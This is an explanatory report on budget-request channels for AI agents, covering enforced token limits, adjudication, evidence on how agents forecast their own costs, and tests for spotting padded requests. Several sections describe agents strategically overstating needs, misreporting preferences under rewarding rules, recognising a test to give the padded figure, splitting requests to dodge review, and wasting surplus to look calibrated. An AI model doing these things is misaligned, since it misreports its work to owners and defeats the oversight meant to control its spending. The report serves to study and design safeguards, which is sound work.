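# Safeguards on budget-request channels for AI agents

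## What a budget request is and why an agent may overstate it

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and searching the web, and uses the results to choose the next step. Each step costs money because providers charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. An agent rereads the growing record of its work at each step, so a long task can consume millions of tokens. Companies have begun to limit this spending. Uber said in April 2026 that it had spent its annual AI budget in four months, and Mint reported in June that Uber now limits each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month per coding tool.

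A fixed limit on an agent's tokens, money or working time will sometimes stop work that should have continued. A budget-request channel is the approved way for the agent to ask for more. Whoever answers the request usually knows less about the task than the agent does, and the agent can take advantage of this by asking for more than it believes the task needs.

Overstatement by agents is so far a risk predicted from economic theory and from how people behave when they request money or computer time. Current agents often underestimate their needs instead. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on coding tasks, and all eight underestimated the tokens they would use. The case for safeguards is that a channel's rules can reward overstatement, and those rules may outlast the forecasting errors of today's models.

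### The parts of a channel

A working channel needs an enforced limit, a requester, an adjudicator, a grant and a record of use.

An agent has no need to request a higher limit if it can run past the one it has. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, for example, describes a feature that gives the company's model Claude a token allowance and a running countdown, but calls the allowance "a soft hint, not a hard cap". An enforced limit is applied by software outside the model. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) describes a controller that calculates the most each model call could cost before making it. If that amount exceeds the remaining budget, the controller does not make the call. Otherwise, it reserves the amount, records the actual cost after the response, and returns the rest to the budget. In OpenAI's hypothetical example, a support ticket has a budget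 of two cents. The first reply costs one cent and a second could cost 1.46 cents, so the run stops with one cent unspent. Docker's *Budget* can limit tokens and working time as well as cost, and a run stops when it crosses any of these limits.

The requester is the agent, or a program that asks on its behalf. The adjudicator is the person, model or rule that decides the request. The grant is the amount the agent may then use, and the record of use shows how much it used. Without that record, nobody could later compare a request with what the agent needed.

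*Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a run Avilla carried out on Anthropic's platform that shows how most of these parts work. The agent had to write a market brief using web searches, under a deliberately low cap of $0.10. It made eleven tool calls and hit the cap before writing any of the brief. The platform let the current model call finish, which brought spending to $0.12, and then paused the session with its files and conversation intact. Avilla raised the cap to $5.00, and the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished the brief at a total cost of $1.83.

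In that run the agent made no request. Avilla suggests that, for unattended work, the platform notify a supervisor process, which decides whether to raise the cap. A full request would add a message from the agent when the run pauses, saying what it has done, what remains, how much more it is requesting and why. The adjudicator compares this message with what it knows and grants all, part or none of the amount. The agent then continues or wraps up with what it has. At the end, the record would show that the agent used $1.83 of a $5.00 grant. If the task needed all $1.83, the other $3.17 was slack, the amount by which a grant exceeds the need.

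Channels with an explicit request step exist on a small scale. *Budget & Economics System*, the documentation of an open-source agent, describes a dialog that appears when the budget is nearly gone and asks the user to grant or deny an extension. If the user doesn't respond within 60 seconds, the extension is denied. By default, a session allows three extensions, at least two minutes apart. An agent may ignore the channel, however. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* reports a test in which a coding agent never called its request tool in over 5,000 turns.

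### Other routes to a higher limit

All of this assumes that the agent cannot raise the limit another way. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents that bills companies by use, was a counterexample in 2025. According to *Two Clicks to $1M*, by the security firm OX Security, a new developer at the firm used up the team's monthly Cursor budget within hours. After being notified, he opened his settings and found that he could raise the whole organisation's limit to more than $1 million, although he was not an administrator. The administrator received no notice of the change. Cursor's documentation stated that admins could increase the limit, which a reader could easily take to mean that nobody else could. OX Security wrote to Cursor on 3 December 2025 and had received no reply when it published.

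The account comes from a firm that sells security products, and ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company’s entire Cursor budget in one sitting* relies on the same firm's account. But Cursor's own help page, *Spend limits*, supports the main point. It says that any member on older team plans can change the team's limit unless an administrator has turned on a setting that forbids it, while only administrators can change it on the newer plan. It also says that enforcement is not instant, so use can briefly exceed the limit.

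The developer was a person, but an agent able to act through his account would have had the same power. However carefully an adjudicator examined each justification, the agent or a hurried user could still change the limit in the settings. The requester therefore must not be able to change the limit, and the budget's owner should see a record of every change. OX Security checked Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's platform and the code editor Windsurf, and found that all three met the first requirement because ordinary users could not change spending limits.

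Each budget in Avilla's example limits spending within one session, including spending by helper agents. An agent with permission to open new sessions could therefore get more budget without requesting it, unless the account also had an overall limit.

### The standard example

Suppose now that the limit holds, and consider how much an adjudicator should grant. One example will serve for the calculations from here on. A coding task needs 100,000 tokens with probability 0.6, 200,000 with probability 0.3 and 400,000 with probability 0.1. Its mean need is

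0.6 × 100,000 + 0.3 × 200,000 + 0.1 × 400,000 = 160,000 tokens.

The figures are invented, but a wide spread is realistic. Bai and colleagues had each model attempt each of 500 real software issues four times. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task.

The table assumes that the agent stops when it has finished and that a task cut off at its limit yields nothing.

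| Grant (tokens) | Chance of finishing | Mean slack | Mean tokens used | Tasks finished per million tokens granted | Tasks finished per million tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 60% | 0 | 100,000 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 160,000 | 60% | 36,000 | 124,000 | 3.75 | 4.84 |
| 200,000 | 90% | 60,000 | 140,000 | 4.50 | 6.43 |
| 400,000 | 100% | 240,000 | 160,000 | 2.50 | 6.25 |

Granting the mean, 160,000 tokens, is a bad choice. No task could need more than 100,000 but fewer than 200,000, so an agent granted 160,000 finishes exactly as many tasks as one granted 100,000 and uses 60,000 more tokens on each failure.

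With a grant of 100,000, the owner loses four tasks in ten and the tokens already spent on them. The loss is smaller if the platform keeps the unfinished work, as it did in Avilla's run, because the owner then faces only a delay and a second decision.

The harm from too large a grant depends on what happens to the unused tokens. If they return to a common pool, a grant of 400,000 is almost as efficient as one of 200,000, as the last column shows. If they stay reserved for one task, a million tokens finish 2.5 tasks instead of 4.5. Agents also do not always stop when more work no longer helps. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy on a given task levelled off at intermediate cost, while the expensive runs contained far more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. The models also tended to use more tokens on the tasks that all of them failed than on the tasks that all of them solved,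 and a tight limit would have cut some of that work short.

Companies that divide capital among their divisions can invest too little where capital is productive and too much where it is not. *The Capital Budgeting Process* (Harris and Raviv, 1996) traces both errors to dispersed information and conflicting incentives.

### Why overstating can pay

An agent benefits from overstating its budget request if it has more information than the adjudicator about how much it needs, and if running out would make it fail the task while a surplus would do it little harm.

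The agent knows more than the adjudicator because it does the work. Bai and colleagues point out that the agent that will carry out a task has privileged access to what determines how many tokens it will use: the files it would explore, the tools it would call, and how deeply it would plan. Suppose an agent has opened the repository and seen that the change touches one file. It is now nearly sure that 100,000 tokens will be enough. An adjudicator who has read only the task description still holds the original odds and cannot dismiss a request for 400,000, because one task in ten needs that much.

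The difference in costs can be put in a formula. Let *L* be what the agent loses if it fails the task and *c* what it loses for each unused token. For an agent that holds the standard odds, a grant of 400,000 in place of 200,000 raises the chance of finishing by 0.1 and the mean slack by 180,000 tokens. The larger grant is better for the agent when

0.1 × *L* > 180,000 × *c*,

that is, when a failed task weighs more than 1.8 million times as much as one unused token. If the channel charges nothing for slack, *c* is zero and any dislike of failure is enough. The adjudicator has other tasks to supply, so for it *c* is well above zero. The conflict comes from that difference.

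Suppose the adjudicator asks an agent for the amount that will suffice in 90% of cases and grants whatever the agent requests. The honest answer is 200,000. This is 40,000 more than the mean need, and the excess is a safety margin, the part of an honest request that covers uncertainty. If the agent answers 400,000, it raises its chance of finishing from 90% to 100%, but the additional 200,000 is padding, because the agent believes that 200,000 would suffice in 90% of cases.

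This calculation gives an agent reason to pad its request even if it wants only to finish its task and would leave every surplus token unused. Economic models of budgeting often assume that the requester wants resources for their own sake. *Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets* (Malenko, 2011), for example, models a division manager with "empire-building preferences" who privately observes investment projects, while headquarters can audit each project at a cost.

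Supercomputer users often request more time than they need. A user states a time limit for each job, and the scheduler kills any job that runs past it. *A Reinforcement Learning Based Backfilling Strategy for HPC Batch Jobs* (2024) gives this as the reason why users ask for too much. For *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing* (2015), Chen, Poon and colleagues interviewed scientists and staff around a US supercomputing centre. One scientist's smaller simulations typically finished in about 20 minutes but had sometimes taken 45, so the scientist requested an hour "in order to avoid failure completely", even though longer requests can wait longer in the queue. Another scientist's team had asked for 62 million hours of computing and received 50 million. The conclusion was that they should have asked for 75 million, because they really needed 62. A cut of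 the same proportion would have left them with about 60 million. If an adjudicator trims every request, honest requesters therefore learn to ask for more than they need.

The resulting gaps can be large. *Duration-Informed Workload Scheduler* (Loreti, Leone and Borghesi, 2026) reports that 628,977 jobs on an Italian supercomputer had a mean requested limit of 1,038 minutes and a mean run time of 43 minutes. The limit was too short for only 1.4% of jobs. Not all of that gap is padding. At least half of the jobs carried the 24-hour maximum, which suggests that many users never made an estimate, and a quarter ended within about a second, possibly because they crashed on launch.

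Those were human users. The nearest evidence on language-model agents comes from *matching mechanisms*, which are rules that assign people to places, such as pupils to schools, based on the preferences they report. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents misreported their preferences thoroughly under a rule that rewards misreporting, and were more truthful under one that does not. The experiments involved no budget requests, and reporting a preference differs from forecasting token use. But they show that agents can find a profitable misstatement when a rule allows one, and that changing the rule can remove the opportunity.

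### How to judge a safeguard

Four quantities measure what a safeguard achieves and what it costs.

- **Honest needs refused or delayed:** how often a task that deserved more did not get it, or got it late. A denial because nobody answered within a minute counts here.
- **Slack granted:** how far grants exceed needs, on average.
- **Cost of deciding:** the tokens, money and staff time that go into preparing and judging a request. Preparation alone can be expensive. When Bai and colleagues had agents inspect a task and forecast its cost, the forecast took less than 6% of the cost of the task with GPT-5.2 and more than twice that cost with two older Claude models.
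- **Remaining gain from overstating:** how much better an agent does with its most profitable false request than with an honest one.

An owner could adopt either of two crude rules at opposite extremes. If the owner gives every standard task 200,000 tokens and hears no requests, deciding uses no resources and agents can't gain by overstating, but one honest need in ten goes unmet. If the adjudicator instead grants every request in full, every need is met, but agents that ask for 400,000 tokens each time leave a mean slack of 240,000 and still gain the full ten percentage points from overstating.

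A safeguard between these two has to save more tokens than it uses. Suppose a check uses 10,000 tokens and cuts a padded request from 400,000 to 200,000. If grants reserve tokens, the check frees 200,000 for other tasks, far more than it uses. If unused tokens return to the pool and agents stop when they are done, the check lowers mean use by only 20,000, all of it from the one task in ten that really needed 400,000.

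## Honest safety margins and strategic padding

An adjudicator who cuts every large request will cut honest ones too, because an agent can have good reason to ask for far more than it ends up using. Suppose the owner of the standard task tells an agent to ask for enough to finish with 95% probability. Since 200,000 tokens would suffice in only 90% of cases, the agent must ask for 400,000. On average, it will leave 240,000 unused.

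None of that surplus is padding. Padding depends on what the agent believed when it made the request and on the probability of finishing that the owner asked for. Let *Q(p)* be the smallest amount that the agent believes will suffice with probability *p*. If the owner asks for probability *p* and the agent requests *R*, then

safety margin = *Q(p)* − mean need,

excess over belief = *R* − *Q(p)*.

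The excess is padding if the agent added it because it benefits from asking for more. With a 95% target, a request for 400,000 contains a safety margin of 240,000 and no excess. With the 90% target used earlier, 200,000 of the same request is excess. An owner who says only "ask for what you need" has set no target, so nobody can work out how much of the request is padding.

The record of use can also make a padded request look honest. An agent that pads its request from 200,000 tokens to 400,000 will still use every token one time in ten, and the record of that run will show no slack. An agent that has read the code and is nearly sure that 100,000 tokens will be enough is overstating its need if it asks for 200,000, but the request looks modest to anyone still relying on the original odds.

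Honest margins tie up many tokens partly because each request includes its own margin. Ten agents with ten independent standard tasks, each told to aim for a 95% chance of finishing, would request 4 million tokens in total. A shared pool of 2.1 million would have about a 96% chance of covering all ten tasks, because they are unlikely to all need unusually many tokens at once. An owner who wants to set aside fewer tokens can pool the reserve or accept a lower chance of finishing.

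### Four causes of a wrong request

An agent can make a sound forecast and still request too much or too little, simply because the task's actual need falls at the low or high end of the forecast range. More information before the request would narrow that range, but a penalty would not.

An agent that forecasts poorly is wrong about how much it will need. It can report its estimate honestly and still ask for several times too much or too little. Its owner can compare past forecasts with past use and correct for the error.

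A trained habit of caution is a different fault from strategic padding. If training rewarded finished tasks and did not penalize token use, a model may routinely request more than its own forecast supports, even when it gains nothing by doing so. This excess is not part of the safety margin. Changing the channel's rules would not remove it, but more training or a fixed deduction from the model's requests might.

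The remaining cause is strategic padding, which is a response to the payoff. The agent asks for more when the rules reward larger requests and for less when they don't, so this is the only cause that better rules can remove directly.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how training can set a model's level of caution. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast the tokens it still needed in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. When the training examples used ranges a tenth as wide as the remaining need, the model's ranges contained the true figure 26% of the time. When the same model was trained for the same puzzle on ranges 1,000 tokens wide, in a game capped at 2,500, its ranges did so more than 90% of the time, but their midpoints were typically off by 170%. These were forecasts, not budget requests, but an adjudicator who saw only the wide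 ranges could easily have suspected deliberate padding.

### How well agents forecast their own needs

Bai and colleagues had each model forecast its token use three times for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means those forecasts account for about 15% of the variance in use. Input tokens, which make up most of the cost, were harder to forecast than output tokens for every model except Kimi K2. Input-token forecasts stayed in a narrow range even when actual use reached the millions.

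The models underestimated their costs even with a worked example in the prompt. Without the example, most models did not produce a usable estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still did, but their underestimates grew and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. An agent's "own belief" about its costs therefore depends partly on the prompt.

Human judgement of the task is not an easy substitute. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long a developer would need to fix each issue. Of the issues rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average issue rated at over an hour.

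Some of the error is unavoidable because the same agent uses different amounts on the same task. Bai and colleagues found a gap between runs of up to thirtyfold on a single task, but the average gap across all 500 tasks was twofold. These figures are compatible because large gaps can be rare. If one task in a hundred had a ratio of 30 and the others had a ratio of 1.7, the average would be about two.

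The standard example falls between these figures. If all its uncertainty came from chance differences between runs, four runs would show an average ratio of about 2.5 and never more than 4. Real tasks have a longer tail, so an honest request at the 99% quantile may need to be many times the typical cost, while one at the 80% quantile stays fairly close to it. Expensive issues also varied more from run to run, so honest margins should grow with the size of the task.

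Lin and colleagues tested forecasts during the work as well as before it. They recorded a model's run, replayed it turn by turn, and at each turn asked the same model to estimate a range for the resources it still needed or to say that the task had become impossible. They did this with five models in four settings: Sokoban, information search, SWE-bench and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space. Underestimates were more common than overestimates in all twenty pairings of model and setting. On the SWE-bench tasks that each model solved, the best forecaster, GPT-5.2 Instant, gave a range that contained the true figure 44% of the time, while the worst, Qwen3 235B, did so under 7% of the time.

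Training improved the ranges unevenly. After training, Qwen2.5-7B reached 56.7% coverage on information search and 78.5% in the warehouse. The abstract's figure of no more than 47% comes from the same model on Sokoban, with ranges of moderate width. Training also transferred poorly across tasks, with trained models keeping only 17% to 36% of the score they had reached on the task they trained on.

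The models were also slow to predict their own failures. On failed runs, they still classed success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Such an agent would request more tokens in good faith for work that cannot succeed, so an adjudicator sometimes has grounds to refuse even an unpadded request.

Newer models still state ranges that are too narrow. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) asked agents for the 5th and 95th percentiles of their token use, a range that should contain 90% of outcomes. The ranges agents gave before starting work contained 52.7%. A statistical forecaster trained on records of earlier runs reached 82.0%, with ranges about twice as wide. The gap in accuracy was much smaller for single best guesses. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, the mean error was 152,000 tokens for the agent and 144,000 for the forecaster. The agent could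 predict its likely token use about as well as the forecaster, but it was poor at judging how wrong its estimate might be, which is what a safety margin depends on.

Forecasts of time can err the other way, by being too high. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would take over each of 68 tasks, such as debugging code or summarising a text. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o, but only 0.55 and 0.78 times for two small open models. Garikaparthi argues that this is because models have read how long people take over such work but cannot observe their own speed. GPT-5 was also among the models that underestimated their tokens in the coding experiment. The comparison is loose because the tasks were different. Still, an agent built on GPT-5 might well ask for too many minutes and too few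 tokens without a motive for either.

When an honest agent underestimates its needs, correcting its forecasts from past records is safer than tolerating padding, even though padding can bring its requests closer to the true need. If the agent's stated 90% quantiles have covered its actual need only half the time, the owner can find the multiplier that would have made them sufficient nine times in ten and apply it to new requests. This works as long as the agent keeps forecasting in the same way. If it started padding, the multiplier would inflate the padding too.

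### What people do when padding pays

Laboratory experiments on human budgeting isolate people's response to the payoff from padding by removing uncertainty about costs. Church, Kuang and Liu (2019), in *The effects of measurement basis and slack benefits on honesty*, had 81 students play a factory division manager requesting money for steel. Each student knew the exact cost, while a fictional headquarters knew only that it was between $1,000 and $1,500 and granted every request in full. The student kept 10% of the money left over after paying for the steel. Because the students knew the cost, they needed no safety margin, and every dollar they requested above it was padding.

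The experiment ran for six rounds, one of which, drawn at random, determined the payment. Half of the design varied the unit: some students asked in dollars and others in pounds of steel, at a known price of $1 a pound. The other half varied the reward, which was either cash or tokens that the students exchanged for the same amount of cash in another room. The money at stake was identical throughout. Church and colleagues scored honesty as

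1 − (request − true cost) / (1,500 − true cost),

which gives 1 for the truth and 0 for the largest possible request.

| Unit of the request | Paid in cash | Paid in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pounds of steel | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Dollars | 0.07 | 0.12 |

At a true cost of $1,250, a score of 0.07 corresponds to a request of about $1,482 and a score of 0.26 to one of $1,435. On average, each of the four groups took between 74% and 93% of the available padding. The differences between groups are less certain because each group had only 17 to 24 students, individual scores varied widely, and the test of whether the unit's effect depended on the reward gave a one-tailed p-value of 0.043.

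In an earlier experiment, Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) found that managers reported less honestly when other employees shared the benefit of the slack. They attribute this to the excuse that sharing provides. An agent's surplus also tends to benefit someone else, because it makes the user's task more likely to finish. But the human effect depends on the excuse making misreporting feel more acceptable, and a model may not be reluctant to misreport in the first place.

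Other parts of these findings may not carry over to models either. The students wanted cash, while an agent's payoff is usually a finished task. The students also knew the true cost, which an agent rarely does. Their honesty varied from person to person, so a firm with many managers gets a mix of more and less honest requests, while a company that runs a thousand copies of one model may get the same habit in every copy.

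Human restraint may be a poor guide to an agent's behavior, especially when a user wants the agent to overstate its needs. Neuroscience News' *When Machines Become Our Moral Loophole* describes research with 13 experiments and more than 8,000 participants, in which AI models followed dishonest instructions more consistently than human agents did. People also cheated most when they could give a machine a broad goal without spelling out the dishonest act. A user who tells an agent to make sure it never runs out could cause padding this way. An agent's promise to ask only for what it needs offers little assurance, since Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* that leading models easily break public promises for self-interest.

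### Asking again with the payoff removed

Three tests can help an owner distinguish padding from the other causes. The table shows the expected result of each test when only one cause is present. These expectations come from the definitions above, not from trials on agents.

| Cause | Request once the payoff is gone | Overruns compared with the stated quantile | Requests heaped under an approval threshold |
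|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Same | About as many as stated | No |
| Poor forecasting | Same | Too many or too few | No |
| Trained caution | Same | Too few | No |
| Response to the payoff | Lower | Too few | Likely, if the agent knows the threshold |

For the first test, the owner copies the agent at the moment of its request, so that both copies have read the same files and done the same work. The owner tells one copy that its figure will set its grant, and the other that the grant is already fixed and its figure will only go into a cost log. Because a model's answers vary, the owner repeats this over many tasks and compares the averages. If the copies told that their figure sets the grant ask for 400,000 tokens on average and the others ask for 200,000, the influence over the grant has added 200,000 tokens to the request. The same comparison could expose other distortions, such as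 an agent overstating its confidence when a user is choosing between agents.

This test cannot detect padding if the second copy behaves as though a higher figure could still get it a larger grant. A model may expect the cost log to affect its grant, and it would be right if the owner later used the log to set budgets. A model that recognises the test can give the padded figure both times. Asking a single copy both questions is even worse, because a lower second answer would contradict the first in the same conversation.

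The test can also show padding where there is none. With nothing at stake, an agent might inspect the code less carefully and miss work it would otherwise have counted. Wording matters too, at least for people. Among the students paid in cash, the change from dollars to pounds moved the honesty score from 0.07 to 0.26, although the payoff stayed the same. The two prompts should therefore differ only in the sentence about the grant.

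### Counting overruns

An owner who asks for 80% quantiles can check how often they prove too small. If need varies smoothly and the forecasts are right, one request in five should overrun. Among 50 independent requests that makes about 10. The chance of none at all is

0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000014,

or about one in 70,000.

The owner can look closer before a result is that extreme. Five overruns or fewer is a reasonable threshold, because an honest and accurate agent would have that few about 5% of the time. This check can still miss moderate overstatement. An agent that reports its 90% quantile as its 80% quantile would have five overruns or fewer in about 62% of such batches, so the check would miss it in the other 38%.

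The arithmetic changes when token needs take only a few distinct values. In the standard example, the honest 80% quantile is 200,000 tokens, which suffices 90% of the time. An honest agent would then average five overruns in 50 requests, and the probability of none would be about 0.005. With a 95% target, an honest agent would request 400,000 tokens and never overrun, so zero overruns would not be a sign of padding.

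Tasks from the same project are rarely independent. A slow test suite or a change of model can raise or lower the resource use of all 50 tasks together. In the extreme case where one common factor decides every outcome, an honest agent has a 0.8 probability of no overruns.

Trimming requests also makes the count unreliable. If an agent asks for 400,000 tokens, receives 200,000 and runs out, nobody knows whether 400,000 would have been enough. The owner has to grant at least a random sample of requests in full to keep the test usable.

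If an agent clearly overruns its budgets too rarely, its requests were too large, but the cause could be honest overestimation or deliberate padding. A model that overestimates its working time sixfold, as GPT-5 did on Garikaparthi's tasks, would rarely overrun a time limit based on its own forecast, whatever its incentives. Padding can also go unnoticed when an agent underestimates its needs. If its honest estimate of the 80% quantile would suffice only half the time, the agent can pad its requests until they suffice 80% of the time, and its record will look perfectly calibrated.

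An agent that knows about the test can also pass it by heavily padding its requests for 40 large tasks and deliberately asking for too little on 10 small ones, which produces exactly the expected 10 overruns. Comparing overruns within groups of similar-sized tasks makes this harder. The agent can also waste its surplus so that a grant that was too large appears to have been too small.

### Requests just under a threshold

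Suppose a platform automatically approves requests of up to 250,000 tokens and sends larger ones to a person. How many tokens a task needs doesn't depend on that limit, so honest requests should be about as common just below it as just above it. If the band just under 250,000 holds 60 requests and the neighbouring bands hold about 20 each, about 40 of the 60 are there because of the rule.

When requests heap up just below the review line, the distribution around the heap hints at whether agents are understating or padding. If requests are scarce just above the line, agents have probably understated larger needs to avoid review. If requests are scarce further below it instead, agents have probably padded smaller needs up to the most they could get without review. An agent may also have split one large request into two that each pass automatically, which the owner can detect only by adding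 up the requests for each task.

Heaps can also have innocent causes. Agents and people like round numbers, such as 250,000. Some tasks come in only a few sizes, as in the standard example, where honest requests can only be 100,000, 200,000 or 400,000. A heap at a maximum can mean that nobody made an estimate, which is probably why at least half of the jobs on the Italian supercomputer had the 24-hour limit.

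Moving the threshold gives better evidence. If the owner changes it from 250,000 to 237,000 and the cluster of requests moves with it, neither round numbers nor natural task sizes can explain the change. This test works only if the agents know about the new threshold, and it misses an agent that adds half to every request, because that padding creates no cluster at either threshold.

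## What a reward or penalty means for a language-model agent

A charge for unused tokens deters padding only if it affects how the agent chooses its request. The same is true of a quota that limits large requests, or a score that rewards accurate forecasts. A language model has no use for cash, so the designer has to work out how a penalty could affect the agent's next request and how heavily the agent would weigh it against finishing the task.

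Suppose an agent with the standard odds treats a finished task as worth 100 points and loses points for unused tokens. Asking for 200,000 tokens instead of 100,000 raises its chance of finishing by 0.3 and its mean slack by 60,000. The further step to 400,000, as calculated earlier, adds 0.1 and 180,000. The honest 90% request, 200,000, is therefore its best choice if the charge per 100,000 unused tokens is between

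10 / 1.8 ≈ 5.6 points and 30 / 0.6 = 50 points.

A charge of 20 points would work. But if training has left the agent acting as though a finished task were worth 1,000 points, the workable range becomes 56 to 500, and at 20 points the agent still gains by padding its request. If the agent acts as though finishing were worth only 20 points, the same charge pushes its request down to 100,000, and it fails four tasks in ten. An owner can't look up how much the agent values finishing and has to infer it from how the agent's requests change.

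### Three routes to the model

During training, a penalty lowers an attempt's score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make similar attempts less likely. The model does not have to read the rule for this to work. But the training tasks must include budget requests, padding a request must lower the score, and the tasks must resemble later work closely enough for the habit of not padding to carry over.

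Training also reinforces behaviour that raises the average score, even if the written policy forbids it. Suppose a model loses 100 points for failing a task and none for requesting tokens it doesn't use, while audits cover one request in 20 and always detect padding. If padding a request from 200,000 to 400,000 tokens makes failure 10 percentage points less likely, the model gains 10 points on average. A 50-point penalty for detected padding removes only 2.5 points on average, so this training would teach the model to pad. The penalty would have to exceed 200 points to outweigh the gain.

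Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model how a learner responds when the payoff really does drive its choices. An agent receives a share *α* of the value of its output and pays *c* for each token. Accuracy rises with tokens *x* towards a ceiling *M*, following *M*(1 − e^(−*kx*)), where *k* sets how fast it rises. The agent's best choice is to spend nothing until *α* exceeds *c*/(*Mk*), and then to spend

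*x* = (1/*k*) ln(*αMk*/*c*).

A small reward therefore changes nothing, and above the threshold each doubling of the share adds about 0.69/*k* tokens. Simulated agents came close to this prediction. Language models supplied the accuracy curves for the simulation, but the agents themselves were bandit algorithms, which try options repeatedly and move towards those that have earned the most reward.

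Developers can train language models to use tokens differently. Sreenivas and Larson cite several projects that trained models to regulate the length of their reasoning, though those projects did not penalise padded requests. A trained habit needs no memory between tasks because it is stored in the model's weights. But the weights normally stay fixed while customers use the model, so a fine recorded in deployment changes them only if a developer later trains on the record.

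An owner who rents a model usually cannot retrain it, but can state a reward or penalty in the prompt, such as a loss of 20 points per 100,000 unused tokens. The points cannot be exchanged for anything, so the rule works, if at all, as an instruction. It changes a budget request only if the model works out which request scores best and then makes that request. The model needs no memory because every prompt can repeat the rule, and it may respond even if nobody ever applies the penalty. It also has to weigh the rule against the rest of the prompt, including any demand from the user that the task must not fail.

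*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tested incentive language in prompts in 240 runs, with two models and 60 tasks whose results could be checked. The language had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62), though an experiment of this size could miss a modest effect. Allocating resources differently raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. The experiment measured success, and a promised reward cannot much improve the success of a model that is already doing its best, but it could still change how much the model asks for in a budget request.

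The remaining way to reward or penalize an agent is through later grants in the same deployment. An agent whose requests prove too large might receive less next time or wait longer for an answer. Su sets three conditions for such an incentive. The agent must be able to observe the incentive when it decides, the incentive must depend on verified outcomes, and the incentive must change what the agent can do or gain. Verification is needed because an agent that earns a bonus for reporting success will otherwise always report it.

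The agent must also give weight to its later tasks. If padding gains the agent 10 points now but leads to a cut that loses the agent 40 points later, the cut deters padding only if the agent counts a later point as worth more than a quarter of a present one. In Su's model, memory and a continuing identity determine that weight, and replacing the agent reduces it to zero. An agent that starts every task afresh is in much the same position. In Su's simulations of long deployments, the rate of gaming fell from 33% to 12%, but the simulated agents responded to incentives because Su had programmed them to.

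If an agent doesn't remember earlier sessions, its owner can partly make up for this by putting its record in the prompt, for example that its last ten requests were too large and its limit is now lower. The agent then has a true statement of how its requests affect later limits, but this can deter it from padding them only if it cares about work that another session will do. Even if its requests stay the same, the lower limit restricts how much it can get by padding, though it also blocks honest tasks that need more. When a thousand copies of the agent share one account, a penalty for one copy's request falls mostly on the others.

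### Truthful rules tested on models

Economists have designed rules under which telling the truth is each participant's best choice, whatever the others do. In a sealed-bid *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay if they do, so nobody can gain by bidding anything other than what the item is worth to them.

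In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran this auction 30 times with each of two models, using three agents with private values of 40, 65 and 90. With Llama 4 Scout, the agent whose value was 90 bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. With Llama 3.1 8B, it did so once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The researchers reran the Llama 4 test after finding that their program had sometimes read the wrong number as the bid.

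The smaller model gained nothing from its false bids, because any bid between 75 and 100 wins at the same price when the nearest rival bids about 65. Its bids averaged about one point below the true value, so they look more like imprecision than strategy. The same imprecision would cost money in a closer auction. A bid of 75 would lose to a rival bidding 85 and forgo a gain of 5, while a bid of 100 would beat a rival bidding 95 at a loss of 5.

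Both models gave the item to the right agent every time, so an owner who checked only the allocation would have seen no difference between them. Grants in a budget channel can likewise look sensible while tokens are plentiful, even if the requests behind them are unreliable. The errors in those requests start to matter when tokens run short.

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in several kinds of auction, telling each bidder to maximise its expected profit. In second-price auctions, where the best strategy is to bid one's value, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B mostly bid below their values, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to bid above. GPT-5-mini, the only model in the set that reasons at length before answering, bid its value. People often miss the best strategy too. In one of the human experiments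 used for comparison, only about half of bids followed it and about 40% were too high.

Models that err in different directions need different corrections. If an owner saw one model understate its requests by a tenth, assumed that all agents do the same, and raised every request to compensate, the owner would further inflate the requests of a model that already overstates.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* reports a larger test with results closer to theory. Five agents applied for five places, and each knew everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies easier to find. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of rule, preferences, setting and model, using GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often agents submitted their true ranking.

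| Rule | Truth always best for applicants? | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance: places go provisionally to the best applicants so far | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version: gives applicants better matches | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship: applicants choose in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The human figures in the last row come from experiments with different instructions, so that comparison is rough.

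Theory did not predict every result. Under *top trading cycles*, a more complicated rule in which applicants in effect swap their priorities, telling the truth is also the best choice, yet Gemini's rate of doing so was mostly between 70% and 90%. Agents that lied under the efficiency-adjusted rule often ended up worse off. Lying helped more reliably under the *Boston mechanism*, which makes each acceptance final at once. An honest applicant rejected by a popular first choice may then find the second choice already full.

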